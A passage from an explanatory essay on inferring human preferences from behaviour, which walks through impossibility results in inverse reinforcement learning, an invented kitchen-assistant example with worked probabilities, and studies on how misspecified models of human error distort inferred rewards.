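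Another construction starts from a sensible pair, (*p*, *R*), and reverses both parts. The planner −*p* does with any reward function what *p* would do with its opposite, so (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = *π*. A person who wants health and pleasure and pursues them fairly well therefore behaves exactly like a person who wants illness and misery but is as bad at getting what she wants as the first person is good at it. The two descriptions differ only by two minus signs, so a preference for simpler descriptions can't separate them. A system that inferred the reversed pair would work against the person on everything she cares about.

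These results depend on what counts as a reasonable programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the right pair has a one-symbol name, but they would need to know the right pair first. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that counting a program's running time doesn't solve the problem. Penalising complexity in only the planner or only the reward function doesn't solve it either, because each absurd pair has one trivially simple part.

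The paper's least secure claim is that a sensible pair would be more complex than the absurd ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann present as a conjecture. A sensible pair would have to specify how strongly every bias acts and explain why irrelevant digits seem to affect people's offers for chocolate more than their offers for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and the same person's view can change with the order of the questions. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method without finding one.

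The conjecture could be false even if all this is true. A sensible pair may be complicated, but so is human behaviour, and the shortest program that generates the behaviour may do so through the person's real wants and biases. The paper does not rule this out. Even then, the reversed pair would be about as simple, so a designer who relied on simplicity alone would have no reason to prefer the right answer to its opposite.

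The same behaviour can fit different accounts of what a person wants, if each is paired with a suitable model of their errors. A comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post on an online forum, gives two examples. An AI might conclude that somebody who drinks coffee every morning would really prefer to drink less, or that somebody who has never tried heroin wants it and is abstaining by mistake. Either conclusion could fit the person's behaviour perfectly. In physics, it hardly matters which of two theories you use if they always make the same predictions. The post imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could tell the two theories apart, and an engineer could use either to build the same satellite. The choice matters for a system that serves people, because it acts on the reward function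 it infers as well as making predictions with it.

### Two accounts of the same kitchen

Behaviour alone can fail to separate explanations that the owner's friends might seriously propose, as well as far-fetched ones in which a person wants nothing or pursues misery incompetently. For example, she picks crisps over salad on 80% of evenings but picks salad 73% of the time when ordering a week ahead.

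With two options, the Boltzmann choice rule gives

*P*(crisps) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*))

where *x* is how strongly she leans towards crisps at the moment of choosing. A probability of 80% requires *x* = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386. When she orders ahead, *x* has to be about −1.0, which gives crisps 27% and salad 73%. Suppose that *x* is the sum of what she wants and a push from the situation that has nothing to do with her wants.

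According to Account A, she wants crisps, but when she orders ahead, thinking about the person she feels she ought to be pushes her towards salad. According to Account B, she wants salad, but in the evening, being tired and having crisps within reach pushes her towards them.

| | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|
| What she wants | Crisps, by 1.386 | Salad, by 1.0 |
| Push in the evening | None | 2.386 towards crisps |
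| Push when ordering ahead | 2.386 towards salad | None |
| Overall lean in the evening | 1.386 towards crisps | 1.386 towards crisps |
| Overall lean when ordering ahead | 1.0 towards salad | 1.0 towards salad |
| Chance of crisps in the evening | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of salad when ordering ahead | 73% | 73% |

The two accounts are equally simple, since each has one want and one push, and the pushes are the same size. But they imply opposite actions for the assistant. If Account A is true, it should keep crisps in the house and be sceptical of her orders. If Account B is true, it should deliver the salad and leave out the crisps.

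Another year of records wouldn't show which account is right. Under Bayes' rule, a new observation changes the odds between two accounts only if they gave it different probabilities. Both accounts give crisps an 80% probability every evening and salad a 73% probability in every order, so 365 more evenings and 52 more orders wouldn't change the odds.

Many other accounts fit just as well. Let *w* be how much she wants crisps, where a negative number means she wants salad. Any value of *w* will fit if the push towards crisps is 1.386 − *w* in the evening and −1.0 − *w* when she orders ahead. For example, if *w* is 0, she doesn't care which she eats, but the evening pushes her towards crisps and ordering ahead pushes her towards salad. Many accounts fit because the designer is trying to find three numbers, *w* and the two pushes, from data that provide only two.

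Observing her somewhere new, such as at lunch with a colleague, adds a third number but also a third unknown push. If the designer assumed that lunch doesn't push her either way, her lunches would reveal *w* directly. But that would depend on the assumption being right, and one of her friends might say that she only orders salad because her colleague is watching.

It isn't clear that either of her two patterns is a mistake. She may want different food at different times. Armstrong (2020) notes a similar ambiguity in *Learning human preferences*. A person may have a preference for eating that comes and goes with hunger, or a constant preference for eating when hungry, and there is no clear line between the two.

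### How people read one another

People cope with this ambiguity all the time. When a man runs onto the platform as his train pulls out, people assume that he was late, not that he wanted to miss it. If people can work out each other's goals so easily, one might think an AI could too.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to human observers as well. People who reach the same conclusion about the man on the platform must share assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and argue that people can't have learned them from observation alone. Still, they think that with a few such assumptions, it might be possible to learn the rest from data.

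It is disputed how many assumptions are needed to separate wants from mistakes. In the comments on Armstrong's informal version of the argument, one reader describes using a kitchen knife to make a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, and thinks this is enough to reject the idea that he wanted the injury. Armstrong replies that any particular reward function is easy to rule out, but that a great many others remain, including many that are simpler than the right one. The kitchen example supports his reply, because assuming that people are usually better than random at getting what they want rules out the reversed accounts but not Account A or Account B.

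A more specific assumption is that people choose what they want when the choice is easy, but often fail to when it is hard. Somebody who picks the more expensive of two mortgages after reading forty pages of terms probably didn't want to pay more. This is plausible and useful, but it relies on errors being the result of limited thinking. Choosing between crisps and salad takes very little thought, so the assumption can't help identify the mistake when someone picks crisps on one occasion and salad on another.

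How people interpret each other's behaviour also depends heavily on background knowledge. When Evans and colleagues showed people the walks past the doughnut shop, participants who had seen the walker's earlier trips favoured explanations that involved temptation. In a second experiment, 71 people saw similar walks without seeing earlier trips or being told whether the walker knew which shops were open. These participants more often suggested that the walker hadn't known about a closer doughnut shop, had expected a closed noodle shop to be open, or just liked one shop better.

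In a third experiment, 50 people saw a walker choose doughnuts on two trips and the vegetarian café on one. Evans and colleagues describe the 54% who inferred a preference for the café as a majority, but the margin of error was 7 points, so the result is consistent with an even split. Human judgement may therefore be reliable in the case of the man on the platform but much less so in the case of the owner's crisps.

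A system that learned to read people as other people do would adopt their judgements about what counts as a mistake. But those people may agree only because they share a prejudice. If everyone who looks at the owner's records believes that nobody could really want crisps for dinner, they will all choose Account B, even if it is false.

### Inferring wants and biases together

Evans and colleagues wrote some of these assumptions into a program that compares many possible agents, each with its own wants, beliefs, level of random noise and tendency to overvalue whatever is close. It multiplies each agent's starting probability by the probability that such an agent would have taken the observed actions. This lets it infer wants and biases together instead of fixing the biases in advance.

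For the walker who chose doughnuts on two trips out of three, the program gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, because on the café trip the walker had taken a longer route that avoided a doughnut shop. Such a detour makes more sense for a person who expects to be tempted than for one who wants doughnuts. When Evans and colleagues removed temptation from the program, it inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the detour as noise.

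Behaviour can therefore provide evidence about biases once the designer has specified which biases are possible. The kitchen's records might contain similar evidence, such as the owner paying more per gram for small bags of crisps. Under Account B, she does this so that she can't finish a large bag, much like Beth taking her detour. But under Account A, she may buy small bags because shopping, like ordering ahead, makes her think about the person she ought to be.

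The program cannot arrive at this second explanation because the short list of biases Evans and colleagues gave it includes having false beliefs and giving in to something nearby, but not being misled by an ideal. The program therefore assumes that people's mistakes come from ignorance and temptation, and that what they favour from a distance is what they want. Designers make much the same assumption when they treat choices made in advance as authoritative. The assumption may well be right about most people and crisps, but the program can't test it using their choices about crisps.

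More recent work applies joint inference to other kinds of bias. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, estimate from someone's actions what that person tends to overlook. They tested the method on artificial agents in scenes from Waymo's driving dataset, so it has not yet been shown to work on human drivers. If a driver passes very close to a parked car, he may not have noticed it or he may not mind passing close. An observer can attribute the close pass to inattention only by assuming that the driver would have kept further away if he had noticed the car.

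### Learning the biases from data

Since any list of biases may leave out the one that matters, researchers have also tried to learn how people plan. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) introduces the problem with a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. A model that allows only for random error can't distinguish a student who underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier from one who overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

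Shah and colleagues simulated 12 kinds of agent moving around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents gave in to nearby rewards, some could see only a few steps ahead, and others misjudged the risk of slipping. A neural network modelled the agents' planning, taking in a map and a set of rewards and producing actions. Because the researchers had set the agents' true rewards, they could check the rewards the network inferred by measuring how much of the available true reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred ones.

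Because of the impossibility result, the researchers had to add assumptions. They always assumed that an agent plans in the same way on similar grids. One method also assumed that they already knew what the agent wanted in 7,000 of its 8,000 demonstrations, so that the network could learn the agent's biases from those. Another assumed that the agent was close to optimal. It first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the data. For comparison, the researchers also ran this second method without that initial training.

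The table gives results for the agent that made no mistakes. The predictions are for new grids with the same rewards but with the walls moved.

| How the method treats the planner | Available reward collected | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes it is perfect | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Assumes the Boltzmann choice rule | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learns it from tasks with known rewards | 86.9% | 62.0% |
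| Learns it with the rewards, starting near perfect | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learns it with the rewards, without a head start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The network without a head start predicted the agent's actions far more accurately than the other methods, yet the rewards it inferred were almost useless. A designer who chose between these methods by predictive accuracy would have picked the worst one for serving the agent. The network also collected 2.6% for all 12 kinds of agent, despite their different biases. This is most likely because the planner had learned everything about the behaviour, so the inferred rewards hardly mattered, much as in Armstrong and Mindermann's one-line proof.

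With their extra assumptions, the learning methods collected an average of 89.5% of the reward across all 12 agents when some rewards were known, and 86.4% with the near-perfect start. Assuming perfection yielded 67.0%, and assuming the Boltzmann choice rule yielded 79.7%. Shah and colleagues still call their findings mixed, because a neural network only approximates planning. When they replaced it with an exact planner, they recovered 98.1% of the reward for the agent that made no mistakes.

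Each extra assumption separates wants from mistakes differently. Starting from the assumption that people are nearly perfect means treating mistakes as small departures from success. This doesn't help with the kitchen, where the departures in Accounts A and B are the same size. Using known rewards requires somebody to say what the person wanted in some of the cases. A designer can safely assume that the owner never wants to run out of milk, and could study her lapses with milk to see how she goes wrong. But she may not go wrong in the same way with crisps. Shah and colleagues admit that assuming people have the same biases in different tasks is a strong assumption.

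According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), earlier methods that allow for people's mistakes also assume that their policies never change. The paper studies people who are still learning, such as somebody trying a new cuisine, whose early choices may be a poor guide to their tastes. If mistakes are whatever fades with practice, an observer can wait to see what the person settles on. Waiting doesn't help with someone who has spent years both ordering salad and eating crisps, because neither habit has faded.

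### Testing a person by stepping in

As well as watching its owner, an assistant could change something and see how they react. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies when this would reveal a bias. Its simulated user repeatedly chooses between options with unknown success rates and learns from the results, but a biased user misperceives some of those results. The observer sees only which options the user picks.

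Suppose half of a café's meals are good, and a user recognises every good meal but also remembers 40% of the bad ones as good. To the user, the share of good meals then appears to be 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7. This user behaves exactly like an unbiased user of a café where 70% of the meals really are good. Biechy and colleagues prove that for any fixed misperception of this kind, there is an unbiased user in some other world who behaves identically. An observer who sees only the two users' choices can't do better than guess which is which, however long it watches.

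Unlike a fixed misperception, confirmation bias depends on what the user already believes. In the paper, a user with this bias overlooks more failures the more confident she is in an option, and may stay with an inferior option for ever. To detect the bias, the observer arranges a run of failures. An unbiased user will eventually give up on the option, while a sufficiently confident biased user will stick with it. Biechy and colleagues calculate how many failures are enough to tell the two apart at a chosen error rate. They leave open whether observation alone could ever detect confirmation bias, and show that their test can be useless for detecting fixed misperceptions.

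The paper supports its theorems with simulations and some experiments on a small language model, but not with human participants. The test also requires the observer to know what the user would count as a failure. The kitchen assistant could run a version of the test by delivering stale crisps ten evenings in a row. If the owner kept eating them, she might not notice how bad they were, or she might not mind stale crisps.

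### Asking her, or looking inside

The assistant could also ask the owner whether she would rather eat crisps or salad. But her answers are behaviour too, and Christiano's complete table already contains them. If she says "salad", she could be reporting what she wants, as in Account B, or her answer could come from the same push that affects her orders, as in Account A. Armstrong writes that simplicity alone does not rule out a system that treats everything people say about themselves as a "speech act", as one might treat a dishonest politician's speech. The designer has to assume that the owner knows what she wants and is sincere before counting her answer as evidence of it.

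Armstrong describes an optimistic scenario in which a system can learn a lot about people's wants from a few such assumptions. The designers label some examples, perhaps telling the system that the influence of an irrelevant number on a price is a bias. If the system generalises correctly from these labels, it can start to treat psychology papers and novels as information about what people want, rather than as more behaviour to predict. In his pessimistic scenario, wants and biases depend on so many of the same brain processes that the labels don't generalise, and the system makes large errors wherever nobody has corrected it. Armstrong has argued elsewhere that the influence of an irrelevant number is formally very close to a taste. Nobody has shown which scenario is closer to the truth.

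In a comment on Armstrong's post, a reader suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. If the same wants lie behind both, any difference must come from a bias in one or the other. This comparison could reduce the number of labels a system needs, but it doesn't show which is biased. The reader expects approval to be less biased, or at least differently biased. That is reasonable when people judge their own smoking, but less so when they vote on a neighbour's lifestyle.

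Any system that learns a reward function from people's stated preferences has to assume some model of how they arrive at those preferences. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tests whether people can be led to express their preferences in the way the model assumes. If they can, the system will interpret their answers more accurately, but only because the model determines in advance what counts as a proper answer.

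Christiano's table contains only behaviour. Brain data would add to it, and might reveal wants that a person never acts on or mentions. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate what brain data could add with the example of a poker player who holds an excellent hand against an opponent who is betting confidently. She calls. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want her opponent to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and have concluded from his confidence that he is ahead. These wants are opposites, but either would lead her to call.

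If she were a computer program, we could read her code to see what she wanted. A program written to win money would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above 50%, while one written to flatter her opponent would estimate it from his behaviour and call if it was below 50%. We can't read a brain this way because nobody has labelled its parts. Even in a program, a variable called "chance of winning" would only help if it really represented her chance of winning.

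Even knowing an agent's full code can leave open what it wants. Armstrong's informal post describes a simple agent whose entire program is to press one button until an outsider flips a switch, then press a different button until the outsider flips it back. The agent may want to press the first button, in which case the switch works like coercive brain surgery. It may want to press the second, in which case the switch frees it from an obligation. Or the switch may change what it wants. Evening may be such a switch for the kitchen's owner. A brain scan might show that tiredness quietens a region that is active when she orders salad, but the designer would still have to decide whether that region's activity had reflected her wants or suppressed them.

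## What follows when the assumed model of human error is wrong

The kitchen assistant can't infer what its owner wants without a model of her mistakes, and it can't learn that model from her behaviour alone. The designer therefore has to assume one, and it will be at least slightly wrong. How much this matters depends on how fast errors about what she wants grow as the model becomes less accurate.

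### Growing surer of the wrong answer

Suppose Account B is true. The owner prefers salad by 1.0, but in the evening, tiredness and the nearby crisps push her towards crisps by 2.386. The designer doesn't know about this push and fits the plain Boltzmann choice rule to her evening choices. Because she picks crisps on 80% of evenings, the designer infers that she prefers crisps by 1.386, even though she prefers salad.

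More data only narrows the range around this wrong answer. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves an estimate, is 1/√(*n* × 0.8 × 0.2) after *n* evenings. After 100 evenings it is 0.25, and the designer's 95% range would run from about 0.9 to 1.9. After 10,000 evenings it is 0.025, and the range would run from about 1.34 to 1.44. Both ranges exclude the true value of −1.0. Testing the system on new evenings wouldn't reveal the error either, because its forecast of 80% is correct.

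The designer could also include her advance orders, but then the answer depends on the mix of records.

| Choices used | Inferred preference for crisps | Forecast chance of crisps |
|---|---|---|
| Evenings only | 1.386 | 80% |
| Seven evenings for each advance order | 1.01 | 73% |
| Equal numbers of each | 0.14 | 53% |
| Advance orders only | −1.0 | 27% |

With equal numbers of choices from each occasion, she appears almost indifferent, which is true of her on neither occasion. A careful designer would notice that something was wrong, because the system forecasts crisps on 53% of evenings and she eats them on 80%. A model fitted only to evenings would not show this mismatch.

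When the designer uses only data from evenings, the error in the inferred want equals the push that the designer left out. A push of 0.2 would have given an estimate of −0.8, and the assistant would still have stocked salad. The estimate changes sign only if the push is stronger than the want. A rough error model may therefore be good enough for strong wants. A small unmodelled push can reverse the estimate only when the want is weak, which does the owner little harm, so the main danger is large unmodelled pushes.

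Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a more general result. When people take every action at least occasionally, a Boltzmann fit reliably identifies the best plans if and only if, in every situation, they take the best action more often than any other. Under Account B, the owner breaks this condition every evening. If the designer needs to rank all plans correctly, the Boltzmann model can be wrong only about how noisy her choices are. A model that assumes people always choose optimally is unreliable if they depart from that assumption at all.

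### Mistaking circumstances for tastes

A system can also misread people who aren't giving in to temptation if it is wrong about what they know. Steinhardt and Evans describe this problem in their 2017 essay *Model mis-specification and inverse reinforcement learning*. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a system that assumes she knew it was closed will infer that she wanted the walk. If someone keeps forgetting a password, the system might infer that he intends to keep resetting it.

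A system can also be wrong about what the person was able to do. If it treats an impossible action as one the person could have taken, it may infer that they strongly prefer not to take it. Learning from video adds the problem of deciding what counts as an action. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a pilot who is attacked and hits back by reflex. It is debatable whether the blow reveals anything about his values, but a designer who used ready-made software to label actions would settle the question without considering it.

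A person may also fail to notice an option that was available. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she overlooked a cheaper, larger pack in a dull one. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

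Freedman and colleagues tested such errors with simulated people and robots on grids containing patches of lava. The person picked the best route she had considered, and the robot interpreted her choice using its own assumption about which routes those were. The researchers measured how much worse the robot then did than if it had known the routes she really considered. The results depended on how the two sets differed:

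- When both sets included the best route but each also had routes that the other lacked, the average loss was about zero (−0.001).
- When the person had missed the best route, and the robot's set included all of hers and more, the average loss was 0.228. The peanuts are a case of this kind.
- When the person had missed the best route and had also considered routes that the robot left out, the average loss was 2.059.

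The last average is so high because the robot sometimes inferred the opposite of the truth. A person with only bad routes to choose from takes the least bad one. If the robot assumes she could have taken any of several better routes, it infers that she prefers long routes through lava. These failures were rare, since the median loss was zero for every kind of error. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming, when in doubt, that people considered many options. That should prevent some of these failures, but it would also encourage the mistake about the peanuts. The researchers mostly chose the sets at random, so the averages can't show how often real shoppers would cause either problem.

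### When better predictions mean worse inferences

Steinhardt and Evans's third concern is long-term plans. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on day 100. A system that models her as enjoying boring work will predict her behaviour correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A system that models her goal correctly, but wrongly predicts that she will take two days off, will be right on only 98. A designer who chose between them by predictive accuracy would pick the system that is wrong about what she wants.

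Ordinary records make this mistake more likely. A web company's log may show a student reading course notes most days, but not the exam or the job that the reading led to. Companies also tend to have short records of many people, which makes it hard to tell whether two people have different plans or are at different stages of the same one.

Steinhardt and Evans think it reasonable to expect that a system with the correct model of a person's purpose will predict the details of her behaviour better. Somebody studying for an exam, for example, reads different pages from somebody reading for pleasure. But they also point to a discouraging precedent. Linguists have good grounds for thinking that sentences have a tree structure, yet the language models that best predicted the next word had mostly not used it. Steinhardt and Evans suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to what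 a person wants, such as what she does on day 100. To identify those predictions, the designer would already need some idea of her goals.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, found the same problem in data from real people. They asked whether a robot should assume that people are simply doing what they want or are also trying to teach it. Suppose a robot initially assigns equal probability to walking on the grass being allowed or forbidden. If it is allowed, a person who isn't teaching will walk on the grass half the time, while a teacher will always do so to show that it is allowed. The robot then sees somebody take the pavement. The probability that the grass is allowed falls from a half to a third if the robot assumes she isn't teaching, and to zero if it assumes she is.

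Milli and Dragan prove that a robot does at least as well when it wrongly assumes a person isn't teaching it as when it wrongly assumes the person is. A robot that expects no teaching is, by definition, the best partner for a person who isn't teaching, so a robot that expects teaching can't do better with that person. And if people who try to teach do so at least as well as people who don't try, the robot that expects no teaching will do at least as well with them as with people who aren't teaching.

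They then used data from 60 participants who had walked across grids with three colours of tile. Each colour either was safe or lost participants points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Researchers had told some participants that a learner would watch them and that they would earn a bonus based on the learner's score. The robot that assumed people were teaching used a leading model from cognitive science, which had been fitted to these data and predicted people relatively well. Even so, it inferred the rewards less accurately than the simpler robot did, including from participants who were trying to teach. People probably varied in how much they taught, and the simpler robot was less sensitive to this. Letting the robot estimate how much each person was teaching made no difference.

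### How quickly the errors grow

No model of human error will be perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to nearly correct answers. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging result and one encouraging result about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

The discouraging result applies when people choose from a continuous range, such as how far to turn a wheel. For any set of observed choices, Hong and colleagues can construct a person whose behaviour is as close as you like to the assumed model, but whose inferred reward function is wrong by more than half the largest possible squared error. Suppose the owner uses a slider to set how much of her dinner should be crisps. The assistant sees her push it to the very top once and concludes that she loves crisps. But suppose people who want almost no crisps favour a tiny range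 of settings at the top. The range is so narrow that they still rarely choose it, so their overall behaviour is almost exactly what the model predicts. If the owner is one of these people, the assistant has seen one of those rare choices and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

The encouraging result requires people to respond to their wants in an orderly way. Roughly, if an action becomes less attractive as a reward increases, it must not become more attractive again as the reward increases further. Hong and colleagues call the formal version strong log-concavity, and write *c* for how strongly it holds. They also assume that the data would single out the true reward function if the error model were right. On average over possible sets of data, it then follows that

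squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/*c*) × divergence between the person and the model

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with the person's behaviour as the first argument. The inequality limits the squared error, so reducing the divergence to a quarter halves the limit on the error. The condition is plausible for many choices but can fail even in simple ones. The paper describes a small grid on which going up is the best move when a certain reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

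Hong and colleagues tested the relationship on simulated agents that were short-sighted, overestimated their control or were still learning. They also used a game in which players land a spacecraft on a pad and the system must infer where the pad is. They trained a network to imitate ten people, who tended to crash before moving far enough sideways because they hadn't allowed for gravity. As the researchers made the assumed model more like this network, the estimate of the pad's position steadily improved, with no sign that a small error in the model could ruin the estimate. But this was a favourable test, because the system had only one number to infer and all the players wanted to land on the pad.

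Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues measure errors by the distance between the numbers in two reward functions. Multiplying all of a person's rewards by ten would change those numbers greatly without changing her plans, while two people with weak but opposite preferences would have very similar numbers. Skalse and Abate instead use a scale on which 0 means that two reward functions rank all plans in the same order and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders.

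For the Boltzmann rule, they show that a departure is tolerable exactly when the person behaves as the rule predicts for some reward function close to the true one. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a positive result for such cases, including a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the goal of a task. What the system learns then carries over to new settings about as well as the demonstrator's own version of the goal would. Under Account B, the kitchen's owner does not meet this condition, because her behaviour in the evenings fits the rule perfectly for a reward function that ranks crisps and salad in the wrong order.

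Skalse and Abate also prove that many models of human behaviour offer no guarantee against even the smallest departures from them. Someone who barely prefers crisps to salad might pick crisps on 50.1% of evenings, and someone who barely prefers salad might pick crisps on 49.9%, so a tiny error about behaviour can reverse the inferred preference. Their scale counts this reversal as the worst possible error, although either person would hardly care which food they got.

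Another of their results concerns the discount rate, which is how much less a person values a reward for each step she has to wait. Suppose she can make an optional stop on her journey home, and the reward for stopping rises by 95 while the reward for the next leg falls by 100. If she values a reward one step away at 95% of its full worth, the changes cancel out and she behaves as before. If she values it at 90%, stopping becomes more attractive by 95 − 90 = 5. A system that assumes the wrong rate can therefore infer a reward function that fits her behaviour but implies different plans.

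Skalse and Abate show that this can happen however small the error in the rate. But the smaller the error, the larger the hidden rewards must be. If the true rate were 94.9% instead of 90%, the rewards would have to be about 50 times as large to have the same effect. Few people are likely to have enormous rewards that almost cancel out. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out such reward functions might avoid the problem, provided the true one isn't ruled out too.

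Real human errors don't much resemble the fixation on a sliver of the slider, because temptation, forgetfulness and short-sightedness affect broad classes of choices, not just the ones an observer happened to record. In this respect, people are more like the orderly agents in the encouraging theorem. But an orderly bias can still be large. Given the owner's true preference for salad, the Boltzmann rule would predict crisps on 27% of evenings, but she eats them on 80%. The divergence is 0.61 nats, which is more than large enough that the theorem doesn't rule out wrongly inferring that she prefers crisps.

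The designer can't measure that divergence without knowing what the owner really wants. She can measure only how well the model fits under whichever want fits best, and on evenings alone that fit is perfect. This explains how Hong and colleagues can find that better human models give better inferences while Milli and Dragan find that they may not. Hong and colleagues compared people with the model's predictions for the true reward, whereas a designer working from the kitchen's records can compare the owner only with the model's predictions for the inferred reward.

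### Staying uncertain and asking

One reply is that an assistant needn't be right about what a person wants if it treats its estimate as uncertain. This is part of the appeal of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which the person and the assistant share a reward that only the person knows. The assistant's uncertainty gives it a reason to ask her questions, and even to let her switch it off, since she knows better than it does whether carrying on would be good for her. If her mistakes are only random, they should roughly cancel out as the assistant learns.

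An assistant's uncertainty about what a person wants is much less helpful if the assistant is certain of a false account of her behaviour. Suppose it is learning whether she prefers crisps or salad, and assumes that she wants whichever she is more likely to pick. It starts by treating every probability of her picking crisps as equally likely. After 20 evenings, 16 of them with crisps, it puts the probability that she prefers salad at about 0.4%, so it has almost no reason to ask her. If it asked anyway and she said "salad", but it counted her answer as just one more choice, that probability would rise only to about 0.8%.

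The assistant can also miss the evidence that would correct it when the owner's preferences are circular. Suppose she picks crisps over salad, salad over soup, and soup over crisps. When offered all three, she picks soup half the time, salad a third of the time and crisps a sixth of the time. The assistant wrongly assumes she has a consistent ranking. It thinks crisps are worth 0 to her, but it doesn't know whether salad is worth 10 and soup 5, or the other way round. Offering all three costs 1 in extra shopping.

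Whichever possibility is true, the assistant expects her to choose the food worth 10. Offering only salad and soup should yield about 10, and offering all three about 9, so it offers two. She picks salad. Under the Boltzmann rule, this choice is *e*^5, or 148, times as likely if salad is worth more than if soup is. After one dinner, the odds that salad is worth more are 148 to 1, and after two they are about 22,000 to 1. The assistant never offers all three, so it never sees her choose soup. Even an accurate forecast of what she would choose from all three wouldn't help if the assistant kept interpreting her choices as though she had a consistent ranking.

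The same failure can stop the assistant from helping somebody who needs help. Suppose someone can't follow a recipe without a hint, but the assistant assumes she can. When she gives up, it infers that she didn't want the dish. If hints take any effort, it will stop giving them.

### Being uncertain about the errors too

The best reply is to make the assistant uncertain about the error model as well as her wants. If it starts out considering Accounts A and B equally likely, her records won't change that, because they fit both equally well. Stocking crisps would then be better than stocking salad by an average of (1.386 − 1.0)/2, or 0.19 an evening. If it knew which account was true, it could stock crisps under A and salad under B, which would be better than always stocking salad by an average of 1.386/2, or 0.69 an evening. Finding out is therefore worth 0.69 − 0.19, or 0.5 an evening. Watching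 her for more evenings doesn't reduce this value, so the assistant always has a reason to look for evidence elsewhere.

Steinhardt and Evans give an example in which a system does better by allowing for more than random error. Someone has nine days to finish a tedious piece of writing and leaves it until the last day. A system that allows only for random error is very confident after six days that she doesn't care about the task. When she finally does it, the system attributes all of her behaviour to random error and returns to roughly the beliefs it started with. A system that also allows for the possibility that she overvalues immediate comfort never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

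This method's success depends on which possible errors the designer lists and how precisely the designer describes each one. Suppose the assistant's version of Account B sets the evening push at 2.1 instead of 2.386, so that it forecasts crisps on 75% of evenings, while Account A still forecasts 80%. Account B is right about what she wants and only slightly wrong about how strongly the evening affects her. But the assistant, though properly uncertain at first, would come to favour Account A, which is wrong about what she wants. The odds against Account B would be about 13 to 1 after a year of typical evenings and more than 2,000 to 1 after three years.

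The designer could correct this by letting the assistant adjust the strength of the push. Account B would then fit as well as Account A, and the odds would stay even. But if the error model can adjust to fit any evening, her evenings no longer provide evidence about what she wants. The assistant's conclusions then depend on how plausible it found each account at the start. Specifying the details in advance avoids this, but small mistakes in them can make the assistant confident and wrong. Estimating how much each person was teaching did not help Milli and Dragan's robot, which suggests that the problem also occurs outside invented examples.

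Better evidence has to come from cases where somebody knows what the person wanted. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes using such cases to learn directly how behaviour relates to rewards, without writing down a model of human error first. It calls the usual approach, which assumes such a model, highly brittle when the model is wrong. An assistant trained this way on the times its owner forgot to buy milk would be less likely to inherit its designer's theory of human error. But forgetting to buy milk doesn't involve temptation, so those lapses may be a poor guide to her evenings with crisps.

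## What happens when the system acts on its target

If a kitchen assistant wrongly infers that its owner loves crisps, the error does no harm until the assistant orders food. Its orders then change the behaviour it learns from. The owner still picks salad one evening in five, but if the assistant stocks only crisps, she will eat crisps or go without, and next year's records will contain no salad. A system trained on those records would assign an even lower probability to her wanting salad.

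Acting can also magnify small errors. Suppose a social media site gives a user a 20% chance of clicking on one post and a 19% chance of clicking on another. These forecasts are almost the same, but if the site ranks posts by the chance of a click, it will always put the first post above the second. If the one-point difference comes from a snap reaction that the user wouldn't endorse, that reaction determines the order.

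### Longer visits, smaller benefits

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, who told the story of the party guest and the crisps, also built a mathematical model of a website that wants to please its users but can see only how long they stay. Each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and looks through a stream of items such as short videos. Four quantities determine what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective side while it is still interested.
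- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective side still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive side, in which case the user carries on automatically. The paper calls this "moreishness".

The reflective side stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. After that, the user gains nothing from further items and loses *W* on each, but the impulsive side keeps going for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. This gives

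expected length of visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the benefit would be negative, the reflective side foresees this and the user stays away. The table shows an invented case with *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
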